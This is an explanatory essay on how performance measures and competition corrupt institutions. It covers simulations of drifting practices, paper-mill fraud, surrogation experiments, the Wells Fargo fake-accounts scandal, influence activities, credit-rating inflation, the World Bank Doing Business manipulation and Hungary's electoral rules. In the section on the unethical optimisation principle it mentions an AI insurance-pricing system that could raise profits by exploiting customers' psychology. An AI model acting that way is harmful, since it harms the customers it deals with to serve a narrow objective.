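
Over the first 100 rounds, more intense competition makes most contestants work harder and removes some of the less talented ones, but it also removes practices that serve the purpose and discourages the people who use them. These people work especially hard to make up for their lower scores when few contestants lose, but many of them stop trying when nine in ten lose, even if they are talented. This happens even when Braganza switches selection off.

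When the measure and the purpose are 45° apart and contestants care only about winning, purpose output is highest when about 60% of them lose each round. The 2019 version also gave contestants some intrinsic motivation. Purpose output there stopped rising at about 40% losers, but 60% looked best by measured output, so an organiser who looked only at the scores would have made the contest too harsh. The 2022 version reports a similar gap when the measure and the purpose are at right angles, even without intrinsic motivation.

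Braganza then ran the simulation for 10,000 rounds, with an angle of 45° and moderate intrinsic motivation. Practices moved towards serving the measure but stopped before serving it alone. The intensity of competition affected how quickly they reached that point, but they stopped at about the same angle whether it was mild or intense. The final level of corruption depended mainly on the quality of the measure and the strength of intrinsic motivation. In this long run, purpose output was highest when only about 20% of contestants lost. With more losers, practices were no worse, but contestants were unhappier and worked less.

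Practices stop moving towards the measure because motivation affects effort. A contestant whose practice contributes little to the purpose gets little satisfaction from the work, so she is no longer motivated enough to compete, even though each point of score takes her less effort. Braganza calls the resulting state *lock-in*. Contestants value the purpose and know they could contribute more to it, but competitive pressure keeps their practices where they are.

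In another set of runs, contestants could choose their practice angle as well as their effort. Practices settled almost immediately, and about twice as far from pure service to the measure as when contestants could choose only their effort. A contestant who is free to choose can abandon a bad practice she has inherited. But without intrinsic motivation, she has no reason to choose anything but θ = 0, which yields the most score for her effort.

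Braganza argues that the flat record of statistical power fits a stable level of partial corruption better than a slide to the worst possible methods. However, the record could also be flat because power reached its floor before 1960. The simulations do not show how many schools or researchers should fail each year, because Braganza did not calibrate the model to any profession and the best intensity of competition depends on the psychology it assumes. When he made satisfaction rise in direct proportion to the score and let higher scorers have more successors, the peak at moderate competition disappeared. The long-run limit on corruption is the firmer result because it remained after this change.

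That limit also depends on strong assumptions. Contestants know what their work contributes, and all of them care about it equally. Their motivation never changes, so the model cannot show what happens if a newcomer who learns drill from her supervisor also learns to value it. The angle between measure and purpose is fixed too. Nobody improves the measure, removes a contestant for using a bad practice or influences the scorer. Braganza notes that the contest might never reach the long-run state if bad practices are detected late or the contest keeps changing. The speed of drift would then matter more than where it ends, and milder competition would give organisers more time to repair the measure.

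Competition between firms may correct bad measures inside them, since a firm that promotes people on a useless score should lose money and eventually fail. Braganza accepts this, but points out that no comparable process removes a bad measure from a whole academic system or market. Even among firms, competition removes only measures that reduce profit. If a sales target increases profit by misleading customers, firms that use it may survive longer than those that don't.

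### Choosing the best of many strategies

A firm can search through thousands of strategies and choose the one with the highest expected return, rather than wait for a profitable practice to arise and spread. In *An Unethical Optimization Principle*, Beale, Battey and colleagues (2019) calculate how likely the chosen strategy is to be unethical, meaning that customers or regulators may later punish it with a boycott or a fine. In one of their examples, an AI system that sets insurance prices can increase profits by exploiting customers' psychology or their reluctance to shop around. They conclude that the chosen strategy is disproportionately likely to be unethical unless the search takes sufficient account of the possible penalty.

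The calculation assumes that ethical and unethical strategies have the same distribution of returns once penalties are included. If the search ignores the penalties, the unethical strategies appear to have higher returns on average. Their apparent returns also vary more, because the ignored penalties differ in size. Both differences matter when only the strategy with the highest apparent return is selected.

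The effect of a higher average or wider spread of returns among unethical strategies depends on how returns are distributed. If returns are normally distributed, either advantage, however small, makes the probability that the strategy with the highest return is unethical approach 1 as the number of strategies grows, even if only a small fixed share of them are unethical. If returns are exponentially distributed, a wider spread has the same effect, but a higher average alone does not.

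For fat-tailed returns, the probability of choosing an unethical strategy levels off below 1. If the returns of unethical strategies are spread wider by a fraction *s*, the odds of choosing one rise in the limit by a factor of (1 + *s*)^ν, where a smaller ν means a fatter tail. Suppose ν is 7 and 5% of the strategies are unethical. If their returns are spread 5% wider, the odds rise by a factor of 1.4 and the probability rises to about 7%. If they are spread 50% wider, the factor is 17 and the probability rises to about 47%.

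In the calculation by Beale and colleagues, fat tails reduce the danger. Both ethical and unethical strategies have fat-tailed returns, so an ethical strategy can occasionally outperform every unethical one. In the earlier model of merit plus error, fat tails caused the danger because only the error had them.

The principle also suggests that the number of entrants affects who wins a contest. If scores are normally distributed and practices that game the measure have slightly higher or more variable scores, a gaming entrant becomes more likely to win as the field grows, even if the share of such entrants stays the same. The odds grow slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of strategies.

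Beale and colleagues treat returns as independent in most of their analysis, but if thousands of strategies are minor variations on a few ideas, the effective number of strategies is much smaller. They also assume, more doubtfully, that unethical strategies are as good as ethical ones apart from the penalty. An organiser who makes gaming harder, or good work easier, removes that equality and may reverse the result. The principle can help an inspector decide where to look, because unethical strategies should be more common among those with the highest apparent returns than in a random sample.

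### Organised fraud in science

Paper mills produce low-quality or fabricated manuscripts and sell them to researchers who need publications. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied these businesses and the networks around them, using data on retracted papers, editorial records and duplicated images (Times Higher Education, *‘Sophisticated global networks’ undermining science, finds study*). They estimate that the number of suspicious papers published each year doubles every 1.5 years, while the total number of papers doubles every 15 (The New York Times, 2025). At those rates, suspicious papers would quadruple in three years, while the total would grow by about 15%. Retractions double every 3.5 years, so they are falling further behind the number of suspicious papers (ZME Science, *A massive fraud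 ring is publishing thousands of fake studies*).

These figures cover papers that investigators suspect, so some of the growth may reflect better detection. The total amount of fraud is much less certain. The New York Times reports that the researchers estimate there may be 100 times as many paper-mill products as they have identified. *A call for research to address the threat of paper mills* cites an estimate that mills produced between 2% and 46% of the manuscripts that journals received from 2019 to 2021.

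If fraud helps people win academic contests, one would expect it to grow rapidly. In *Confronting the inevitable*, a reply to the study, Singer (2025) calls fraud a business model and notes that academic success still depends on publication and citation metrics. A researcher who buys papers has a longer publication list and so a better chance of a permanent post. She may then supervise students who learn how she got the post, while an honest competitor with a shorter list may leave research. Fraud could spread this way even if no honest researcher ever started cheating.

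But much of the fraud is plainly deliberate, unlike anything in Smaldino and McElreath's model. *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise* (Richardson, 2025) describes editors who colluded with authors to publish many problematic articles. At the journal PLOS ONE, 0.25% of editors handled 30.2% of the articles it later retracted, according to a summary on the news aggregator daily.dev. Such a concentration is hard to explain by careless habits passed from supervisors to students. Fraud could also grow without any honest researcher leaving, if more researchers decide to buy papers as the pressure to publish rises or the price falls.

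ZME Science quotes Richardson as saying that people either buy into scientific fraud or leave science. The share of fraudulent researchers rises both when people choose to take part and when those who refuse leave, which is selection. A rising count of suspicious papers isn't enough to tell how much each contributes.

Screening papers for suspicious text does not separate selection from deliberate choice either. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* flagged papers whose titles and abstracts resembled those of retracted paper-mill products. The flagged share was around 10% at the largest publishers and about 67% among the cancer papers in one journal, *European Review for Medical and Pharmacological Sciences*. A flagged paper may come from a mill, but an honest author who copied the wording of successful papers could write a similar abstract.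 Researchers would need to follow careers to tell the two processes apart. If selection explains most of the growth, people who buy papers should stay in science longer than comparable colleagues, and their students should be more likely to buy papers too. If deliberate choice explains most of it, the same people should start or stop buying papers when the rewards for publishing change.

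## How a measure replaces the purpose inside an organisation

A newcomer whose supervisor teaches her to drill pupils for the test may come to believe that drill is good teaching. This change in belief is called surrogation. A teacher who games the test for a bonus knows that her pupils are learning little and would probably stop if the bonus ended, but a newcomer who believes in drill would carry on without a bonus and teach the next recruit to do the same.

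### Experiments on surrogation

*Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) introduced the term "surrogation" and tested when it occurs. In a typical case, a firm wants satisfied customers and measures satisfaction with a survey. A manager who surrogates treats any rise in the survey score as a rise in satisfaction, even if it comes from a change in the questions. The proposed explanation is attribute substitution, a psychological theory that people who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. In this case, the manager replaces the hard question of whether customers are satisfied with the easier question of what the survey score is.

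In two experiments, managers surrogated more, treating a measure as if it were the strategy itself, when their pay depended on a single measure of the firm's strategy than when it depended on several. The tendency persisted without an incentive, and even when managers had to give up money to maximise the measure. A manager who cared only about money would have stopped maximising it then, so this is the best evidence that beliefs had changed. The first finding also qualifies Ridgway's doubts about adding measures, because a manager with several is less likely to mistake any one of them for the purpose.

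Managers also surrogated less if they had helped to select the strategy that the measures represented, according to Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013) in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*. Only discussing the strategy did not have the same effect. Perhaps managers who choose between strategies have to think about what each is for.

A later experiment shows that belief is hard to separate from self-interest. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, asked 80 online workers to imagine that they managed a city's water treatment plant. They chose among nine cheaper ways to treat the water. All nine met the numerical safety standard, but a consultant warned that they might lower water quality. Half the participants received a fixed $5, and the others received 20% of the plant's savings, converted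 at a set rate. On a scale from 1 to 9, the average choice was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with the bonus, a difference of about one standard deviation.

Akinyele interprets this difference as surrogation. But participants in the bonus group earned more by choosing larger savings, so they may have understood the risk to the water and chosen the larger savings for the money. Akinyele also told half of each group that the city council was rigid and cared only about savings within the standard, and the other half that it was flexible and would heed the consultant's warning. The council's description made no significant difference, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that a more flexible culture protects against surrogation.

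*Surrogation*, a study presented at a research seminar, found that the mere presence of a measure was enough to produce surrogation, even without a bonus, as Ridgway had suspected in 1956. It also found support for the theory that keeping the measure and the purpose apart takes mental effort. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* used brain scans and found that regions that respond more strongly to concrete words than to abstract ones also responded more strongly to phrases describing measures than to phrases describing strategies. That fits the theory of attribute substitution, in which something concrete takes the place of something abstract, although a difference in brain activity does not show that anyone confused a measure with a strategy.

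Acting to raise a measure can also lead people to believe in it. In a 2019 experiment by Jeremiah Bentley, people whose pay depended on one measure distorted their decisions to raise it, and the distortion partly explained why they came to overrate its effect on the outcome. Bentley suggests that they were reducing the discomfort of acting against their own judgement. The effect was stronger among people who care about being consistent, and weaker when participants could explain their decisions in writing. This could make drift hard to reverse, since a teacher who has persuaded herself that drill is valuable may keep using it after the bonus ends.

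### Value capture and the case for simple measures

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's 2024 paper "Value Capture" describes a change in what people want, as well as in what they believe. A person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and lets that version take over her reasoning. For example, she may take up walking for her health and end up caring about her step count. This can happen without a factual mistake, since a researcher may know that citations are a poor guide to good work and still want them more than anything else. Nguyen's later book, *The Score*, compares such measures with the scores in games. A player can forget the points she pursued for an evening more easily than an employee can put aside a score that decides her career.

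Neth agrees that something goes wrong in such cases but replies that simple measures help people make decisions when what they value is too complicated to measure. This reply is stronger for organisations than for individuals. A walker can ask herself how she feels, whereas the head of a large bank cannot visit every branch and needs a number that means the same thing in each. Measures also make managers accountable, because an outsider can check a figure more easily than a manager's impression that all is well.

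This reply doesn't answer Nguyen's objection, because an organisation can use a number to coordinate its staff without their adopting it as their own aim. Yet in an exploratory field study of 27 managers, Reinking, Arnold and Sutton found that senior executives designed dashboards so that staff would treat the measures as the strategy. Operational managers thought that well-tailored dashboards improved results, though this was their own perception. Treating a measure as the strategy, or surrogation, may save everyone a lot of deliberation if the measure is good, but it discourages the people who might have noticed that a measure is poor.

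### Michels and Merton on means that become ends

Sociologists had described similar changes long before the experiments. In *Political Parties* (1911), Robert Michels examined socialist parties, especially the German Social Democrats, that had built large organisations to transform society. These organisations needed full-time officials, who came to depend on the party for their income and standing. A bold policy might provoke the state into suppressing the party, so its leaders became cautious and gradually put preserving the organisation ahead of transforming society.

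In his 1940 essay "Bureaucratic Structure and Personality", Robert Merton called a related process the displacement of goals. An office works only if officials follow its rules reliably, so it trains them to feel strongly about following the rules. They may then apply a rule even when doing so defeats the rule's purpose. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Officials refused Balchen US citizenship because the expedition had interrupted his required five years of residence.

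Neither account depends on a score or a ranking. Michels's party officials protected their own livelihoods, so much of the change he describes comes from self-interest. Merton's officials gained nothing from turning Balchen away, and their attachment to the rule is closer to surrogation. Self-interest and surrogation are hard to tell apart in a real organisation, because the people whose careers depend on a measure also have the most reason to believe in it.

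### The sales contest at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, a large American bank, is the most common example of surrogation in business. William Tayler, one of the researchers who coined the term, and Michael Harris argued in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2019 that the bank had replaced its strategy of building long-term relationships with its measure of cross-selling. Cross-selling means selling additional products, such as a savings account or a credit card, to existing customers. The bank's internal records complicate this explanation, since they suggest that many employees knew the sales were worthless.

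The most detailed account is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), written for the bank's independent directors with the law firm Shearman & Sterling, which conducted 100 interviews. The cross-selling programme came from Norwest, a bank that merged with Wells Fargo in 1998. Its reasoning was sound, since a customer who uses several of a bank's products usually brings in more revenue and is less likely to leave. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the regional branches from 2002 and the whole retail bank from 2007, warned in a 2004 email that relying on one metric would produce "low value, unfunded bad cross sell" that would not increase revenue or retention.

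The retail bank nevertheless required large yearly increases in the number of products sold. Its leaders called the targets "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Daily and monthly "Motivator" reports ranked regions and districts, and some managers phoned their branches several times a day to ask about sales. From 2003, a campaign called Jump into January set higher daily targets for that month. Bankers drew up lists of friends and relatives to approach, and often held back accounts in December to count them in January.

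These pressures changed where employees put their effort, as the multitask model predicts. In early 2012, a banker could earn a quarterly bonus of $250 for about nine qualifying sales a day, or $800 for 13. But employees who admitted misconduct rarely mentioned the bonus. They blamed pressure to meet the targets, and many feared losing their jobs if they fell short. The directors confirmed that managers sometimes dismissed or transferred people for missing targets, but could not establish how many.

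Some employees met their targets by opening accounts that customers did not need or had not authorised. One branch manager had a teenage daughter with 24 accounts and a husband with 21. The annual targets made the problem worse because bankers had to exceed the previous year's total, which already included many useless accounts, so they opened even more of them.

The bank tried to measure quality by tracking the share of new accounts into which customers had paid more than a trivial amount. From 2010 it could reduce district managers' bonuses if this share fell below 85%. Some bankers responded by moving customers' money from existing accounts into new ones to make the new ones look used. Consultants later identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts that might have been opened without permission and funded in this way. Employees also entered false phone numbers so that the bank could not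 survey customers who might complain. Using several measures did not stop employees under pressure from gaming each one, though it may protect managers from surrogation.

### Promotion and the spread of bad practices

The bank also regularly promoted people for high sales. According to Wells Fargo's directors, inexperienced bankers who sold well often became inexperienced managers who thought success meant sales. At least 30% of the retail bank's staff left in every 12-month period from 2011 to 2015, so managers were always training new people. Some managers carried bad practices between branches. One on the East Coast had learned on the West Coast to tell customers that debit cards came automatically with their accounts.

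The clearest case is Arizona, where Pam Conboy took over in 2007 and within two years moved the region from last to first in the sales rankings. Witnesses credited her with some good management, but they also described intense pressure and said that she or her subordinates encouraged bankers to sell customers duplicate accounts they did not need. Tolstedt held her up as an example to others. Regional leaders went to Arizona to study her methods, and she travelled to other regions to teach them. This resembles the copying of winners in the models of selection, except that the bank's leaders organised it. Witnesses said that many regions nevertheless did not adopt Arizona's practices.

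Dismissals worked in the opposite direction. Between January 2011 and March 2016 the bank dismissed about 5,300 employees for breaking its sales rules. They included people who had faked accounts and were caught through carelessness or bad luck. They also included some who had opened accounts that customers didn't need, but the bank's investigators had no category for such accounts until 2015. Before then, selling an unneeded account with the customer's consent was probably safer than faking one, so strict enforcement and high targets may together have favoured unneeded sales. The directors' evidence cannot settle this, because nobody compared the careers of employees who gamed the targets with those of similar colleagues who did not.

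### How leaders read the warnings

In a 2004 memorandum, an internal investigator at the bank reported that cases of sales gaming had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004, and linked them to incentives. Some of the increase may have come from better detection after a task force was set up in 2002. But the bank responded mainly with training, detection and punishment, and kept raising its targets until 2013. The share of new accounts that customers funded fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012.

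Some of the bank's leaders knew that more sales did not always mean better customer relationships. Matthew Raphaelson, who oversaw the targets, encouraged regional leaders to accept ten poor accounts for the sake of one good one. In 2012 he quoted to the chief risk officer the investor Charlie Munger's remark that "high goals increase the percentage of cheating". He knew the targets did some harm but badly underestimated how much. Regional leaders who dealt with branches spoke openly of "junk" accounts and asked for lower targets. Tolstedt's circle thought they were negotiating for an easier year.

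The way senior executives interpreted misconduct is stronger evidence of a change in belief. In 2013, the chief executive, John Stumpf, learned that the bank was dismissing about 1% of its retail employees each year for breaking sales rules. He concluded that the other 99% were behaving properly. Raphaelson found the figure surprisingly low and took it as a sign that the bank's employees were more ethical than the general population. Both treated the number of people caught as the number who cheated. Wells Fargo's directors pointed out that the figure left out everyone who escaped detection, and that the total share involved was more than 1% because the bank dismissed another 1% every year. Stumpf wrote "This is not systemic" to a colleague when the city of Los Angeles sued the bank in 2015.

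Stumpf also had good numbers to rely on. Profits were strong, and surveys showed satisfied customers and employees. The headline measure of cross-selling was nearly accurate. At the end of 2013 it stood at 6.16 products per household, and removing every account that customers had never funded would have lowered it only to 6.14. Removing both those accounts and any accounts or credit cards that employees might have opened or funded without permission would have lowered the measure by no more than 0.04 in any quarter. Gaming could decide whether a banker met her daily target while hardly changing the bank-wide measure, so an executive who watched only that measure would not have seen it.

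The Wells Fargo case seems at odds with the 2013 finding by Choi and colleagues that people who select a strategy are less likely to confuse it with its measure. The executives who set the bank's strategy defended the measure longest, while regional leaders with less influence over the targets objected to it. But Stumpf and Tolstedt had built their careers on cross-selling, whereas participants in an experiment have no past success to protect. The two executives may have defended the measure as much to protect their reputations as out of a mistaken belief in it.

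In 2015 the risk committee of the bank's board asked for the total number of dismissals across the retail bank. A presentation that Tolstedt helped to prepare mentioned 230 dismissals but omitted the total, which for 2014 alone was 1,327. The directors learned of the 5,300 dismissals only when regulators announced a settlement in September 2016. Defenders of simple measures could fairly cite this episode, since the board would have learned more from one honest count than from years of reassuring descriptions.

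### Individual misconduct or the sales model

The bank first blamed individual employees. After the *Los Angeles Times* reported on its sales practices in 2013, Tim Sloan, then the chief financial officer, told the paper he was not aware of any overbearing sales culture. In 2017 the directors reported instead that the root cause was a distorted sales culture and performance management system, which, combined with aggressive managers, pressured employees to sell unwanted products and sometimes to open unauthorised accounts. Sloan, by then the chief executive, accepted their findings in a statement that Wells Fargo (2017) issued the same day.

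The timing of the misconduct supports the directors' view. Allegations rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013, as targets became harder to meet, and fell after the bank began to lower them. The bank also increased its monitoring in those later years, so lower targets may not explain the whole decline. Misconduct was concentrated in places such as California and Arizona, which suggests that local managers mattered as well. But the bank had promoted and praised some of those managers, so their role does not support the explanation that a few dishonest employees were to blame.

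Critics questioned whether the directors could judge a failure in which they were involved. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017) called such inquiries only nominally independent, and noted that a leading adviser to shareholders had recommended voting against all four directors who supervised this one. Bloxham (2017), in *Here’s How Wells Fargo’s Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, argued that the inquiry failed to find the root causes. The directors admitted that they should have demanded more detail and pressed harder for Tolstedt's removal, but they mostly blamed her and other executives. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed, and her lawyers rejected the findings, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Report blames retail executive for Wells Fargo sales scandal* (2017). In 2023 she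 pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination.

In February 2020 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $3 billion to end criminal and civil investigations by the US authorities. It admitted that between 2002 and 2016 unrealistic sales goals had led thousands of employees to provide millions of accounts or products without consent or under false pretences. Its 2016 settlement had cost $185 million and concerned as many as 2.1 million unauthorised accounts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*. The bank raised that estimate to about 3.5 million in 2017 after reviewing a longer period.

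The most unusual penalty came in February 2018, when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its end-of-2017 size of about $1.95 trillion in assets until it improved its governance and risk management. The limit remained in place until June 2025. The bank lost far more business because of it than fake accounts could have brought in. The limit also gave the board a reason to care about controls, which no sales ranking had done.

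The bank abolished product sales goals in October 2016. It raised the share of fixed pay and based the remaining incentives on customer service and retention. These measures were closer to the bank's original purpose, but employees could still game them, as the false phone numbers had shown. The bank also began to email customers automatically soon after an account was opened, to check that they had authorised it. Bankers could still pressure customers into accepting useless accounts, but it became much harder to open one in secret.

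## How contestants gain control of the scoring and the rules

Bankers at Wells Fargo could fake accounts, but they had no say in what the board learned about them. Carrie Tolstedt did, because she helped prepare the presentation that the board's risk committee used to judge her division. Contestants with still more influence can choose or pay the scorer, or write the rules for the next round. Winning then makes it easier to win again, whether or not the winner serves the contest's purpose.

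### When it pays to work on the judge

In their 1988 essay "An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations", the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied *influence activities*, the time and ingenuity people in an organisation spend on swaying its decision makers. The people who know most about a decision often have a stake in it. A plant manager knows better than anyone whether her plant needs new machines, but she also wants the machines. Head office loses her knowledge if it ignores her, but if it listens, she has a reason to spend weeks on her case and leave out the bad news.

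Suppose a promotion is worth $20,000 to an employee, and each extra hour of effort costs her the equivalent of $100. An hour spent impressing her boss raises her chance of promotion by one percentage point, which is worth $200. An extra hour spent on her job raises it by only 0.6 points, which is worth $120. Both are worth doing, but impressing the boss pays better. If a rival does the same, their efforts cancel out and the firm loses an hour of useful work from each.

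The firm can discourage lobbying by reducing the value of the promotion to $8,000. An hour with the boss is then worth only $80 to the candidate and an hour of extra work only $48, so she stops doing both. If the firm instead promoted by seniority, nobody would gain by lobbying, but it would sometimes promote the wrong person. It could also forbid candidates to approach the boss, but he would then miss whatever they might have told him. Rigid rules that look like bureaucratic stupidity may therefore do the firm more good than harm.

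*Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design* (Milgrom, 1988) concludes that firms should limit managers' discretion most where a decision matters a lot to employees but little to the firm. An airline, for example, can let cabin crew choose their routes by seniority, because it hardly matters to the airline who flies to Rome. Filling its top jobs by seniority could seriously harm the airline, so it has to accept some lobbying for them. *Bargaining costs, influence costs, and the organization of economic activity* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) counts such lobbying among the costs of giving anyone the authority to intervene.

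The multitask model leaves out this argument for crude measures. A supervisor who judges the whole of a teacher's work can reward good discussions as well as test scores, but teachers can influence that judgement through flattery, which doesn't work on a test. An organiser may reasonably accept a measure that misdirects some effort because it leaves less room for lobbying. However, that advantage depends on who produces the number and on the organiser keeping control of the rules. Milgrom and Roberts take that control for granted within a firm.

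### Zingales's circle of market power and political power

Large companies can try to influence the laws under which they compete. A company with market power can spend some of its high profits on political influence, then use that influence to obtain rules that keep competitors out and protect its profits. In his 2017 article "Towards a Political Theory of the Firm", the economist Luigi Zingales called this danger a "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that came to rule Florence.

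ProMarket, a publication of the research centre that Zingales directs, explains that firms in competitive markets have neither the means nor much motive to lobby for favourable rules. Suppose a rule is worth $100 million a year to an industry. If 10,000 equal firms share the benefit, each gains $10,000, which would not pay for a lobbyist. A firm with half the market gains $50 million, and it also has the profits to pay for lobbying in advance.

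Research supports the claims that market power leads to political influence and that political influence protects market power, though rarely both in the same study. In "Political Power and Market Power", Bo Cowgill, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti found that American firms tended to spend more on lobbying after they merged. Mara Faccio and Zingales compared mobile phone markets across countries and found that where operators had better political connections, the rules favoured competition less. Neither finding proves cause and effect. Firms may merge and lobby for the same reason, such as an expected change in regulation, and governments that dislike competition may also welcome political connections.

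The main evidence against a strong circle is how little companies spend on political donations. In 2003, Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues asked why there was so little money in American politics, given the value of the policies at stake. If donations reliably bought favourable rules, companies should have been giving far more. But companies can also gain influence by hiring former officials or threatening to close a factory in a politician's district.

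Zingales did not claim that the circle always closes. According to a summary by the CFA Institute (2018), its strength depends on six factors outside the market, including the state of the media, the independence of prosecutors and judges, and campaign finance laws. A dominant company does not automatically control these factors. AIER, an American free-market institute, objects that Zingales overlooks the opposite danger, that governments may take control of companies. The point is fair, but it doesn't weaken his argument, because a government that directs companies can also use them to stay in power.

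Political protection can also end. Florence expelled the Medici in 1494, though they returned in 1512. The US government broke up Standard Oil in 1911 despite its wealth. The circle is best understood as a tendency that some institutions can interrupt, and its average strength is unknown.

### Credit ratings that the borrower pays for

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for ratings, but since the 1970s the companies that issue bonds have mostly paid the agencies that grade them. An issuer wants a high grade because it can then borrow at a lower interest rate, and it can switch to another agency if the grade is lower than it wanted.

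Ratings can be inflated even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies make independent estimates of a borrower's quality, with normally distributed errors that average zero, and the borrower publishes only the most favourable one. On average, the published estimate will be too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the error. With two agencies, the figure is 0.56. An agency that inflates its estimate to win the borrower's fee adds to this error.

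The main restraint on a rating agency is its reputation, since a borrower has no reason to pay for a rating that investors ignore. An agency with a large, secure market share has many future fees to lose if investors stop trusting it. A new competitor reduces the fees it can expect, which may weaken its motive to stay strict. Becker and Milbourn (2009), in *Reputation and competition*, used this argument to question the common view that more competition would improve ratings.

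Moody's and S&P had long dominated the credit rating industry when Fitch grew into a serious third agency. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as competition from Fitch increased, the two older agencies' ratings rose, became less closely correlated with the yields investors demanded, and became worse at predicting default. Together, these changes fit the explanation that the agencies were competing for borrowers' favour, whereas higher ratings alone could have meant that borrowers had become safer.

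However, Fitch did not gain customers at random. If it grew fastest in industries whose ratings were changing for some other reason, its growth would appear to have caused changes that would have happened anyway. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the question for corporate bonds, again using Fitch's market share to measure competition. They compared the view that competition inflates ratings with the view that agencies will not sacrifice their reputations to please issuers. Together, the two studies leave the American evidence ambiguous.

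Evidence from other countries partly supports Becker and Milbourn. A study summarised by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023) found that the large global agencies rated more strictly as their market power grew. In Japan, S&P's ratings of local firms rose after American regulators recognised a Japanese competitor, JCR, which weakened S&P's position there. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* found that S&P's and Moody's ratings of government bonds were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. The effect of competition may therefore depend on who the new competitor is and how the older agencies respond.

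Issuers control the rating agency's fee, but they do not control whether they later default or what yield investors demand. Researchers can therefore check ratings against defaults and yields, whereas they can seldom check a bank's internal sales figures against an outside measure. The study of government bonds also found that stricter regulation of the agencies weakened their tendency to inflate ratings for market share. Issuers still pay for most ratings, although somebody else could choose and pay the agency, as was done with pollution auditors in an experiment in India.

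### The World Bank's Doing Business ranking

The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked about 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. *Statement December 16, 2020* (World Bank, 2020) describes the report's aim as helping countries generate "reform momentum". A government could rise in the ranking by simplifying its rules. It could also put pressure on the bank, which is owned by the governments it ranked.

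After staff reported irregularities in June 2020, the bank paused the report and began a series of reviews. It later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) presents the firm's findings on improper changes to the data for China in the 2018 edition, and for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition.

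China was due to rank 85th in the 2018 edition of the World Bank's Doing Business report, while the bank was negotiating with its member governments for more capital. Shortly before publication, staff looked for ways to raise China's rank and tried adding Hong Kong's data. Niepelt's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings* quotes press reports that investigators found Kristalina Georgieva, then the bank's chief executive, "became directly involved" when these attempts failed. Staff then changed China's data on starting a business, legal rights in borrowing and paying taxes, and China ranked 78th in the published report.

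In the 2020 edition, the changes put Saudi Arabia ahead of Jordan at the top of the list of most improved countries. Saudi Arabia also paid the bank for advice, much as a bond issuer pays for its own rating. Altering scores can also hurt a contestant, and the changes to Azerbaijan's data lowered it from 28th to 34th.

Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" of the investigation (*World Bank kills business climate report after ethics probe*, 2021). Shanta Devarajan, the research director responsible for the 2018 edition, said publicly that she had not pressured him. According to the investigators, she thanked him for doing his "bit for multilateralism", which he took to mean not angering China during the negotiations. In October 2021 the IMF's board kept her in office, saying the evidence did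 not conclusively show that she had played an improper role.

The evidence that staff altered the data is stronger than the evidence about who wanted them to, and participants in the decision under investigation described it differently. Such uncertainty is probably common when a scorer depends on the contestants, because employees who know which result would please an important member do not need to be told to produce it.

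The economist Paul Romer was responsible for the 2017 edition of *Doing Business*. In *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, he writes that the events proved him right to worry about how easily staff could manipulate the rankings. Many countries had similar scores, so a small change to a few indicators could move one country past several others.

Governments had enough influence to make the World Bank's staff anxious, but they could not stop other employees from reporting the changes. China kept its higher rank for about three years, until the bank published corrections in December 2020. The bank ended the Doing Business report in September 2021, on the day it released the investigation. Its successor, Business Ready, scores economies on three separate aspects of their business environment and has no overall ranking, so governments have less to gain from moving up a place or two.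 The bank still scores its own members, however.

### Hungary's electoral rules

An election is a contest whose winner may gain the power to change how the next election turns votes into seats. In Hungary, for example, a party with two-thirds of the seats in parliament can amend the constitution on its own. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won such a majority in 2010 and passed a new electoral law in 2011.

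Hungary's 2011 electoral law cut parliament from 386 seats to 199. Voters elect 106 members in single-member constituencies, and parties fill the other 93 seats from national lists. Previously, many constituency contests went to a second round, which gave opponents of the leading party time to unite behind one candidate. The new law abolished the second round. It also set new constituency boundaries, which later governments could redraw only with a two-thirds majority. Left-leaning constituencies had more voters on average than right-leaning ones. Ethnic Hungarians in neighbouring countries gained the right to vote for party lists, and most of them voted for Fidesz.

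A less visible rule rewarded surplus votes. Many countries with mixed electoral systems compensate parties for votes cast for losing candidates, so that small parties are not shut out. Hungary also began to compensate the winners, with a bonus that grows with the margin of victory. If a candidate wins a constituency by 25,000 votes to 15,000, the loser's party adds 15,000 votes to its national list total, and the winner's party adds the 9,999 votes its candidate did not need to win.

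| Election | Winning party | Share of list votes | Seats | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 (old rules) | Fidesz | 52.7% | 263 of 386 | 68.1% |
| 2014 | Fidesz | 44.9% | 133 of 199 | 66.8% |
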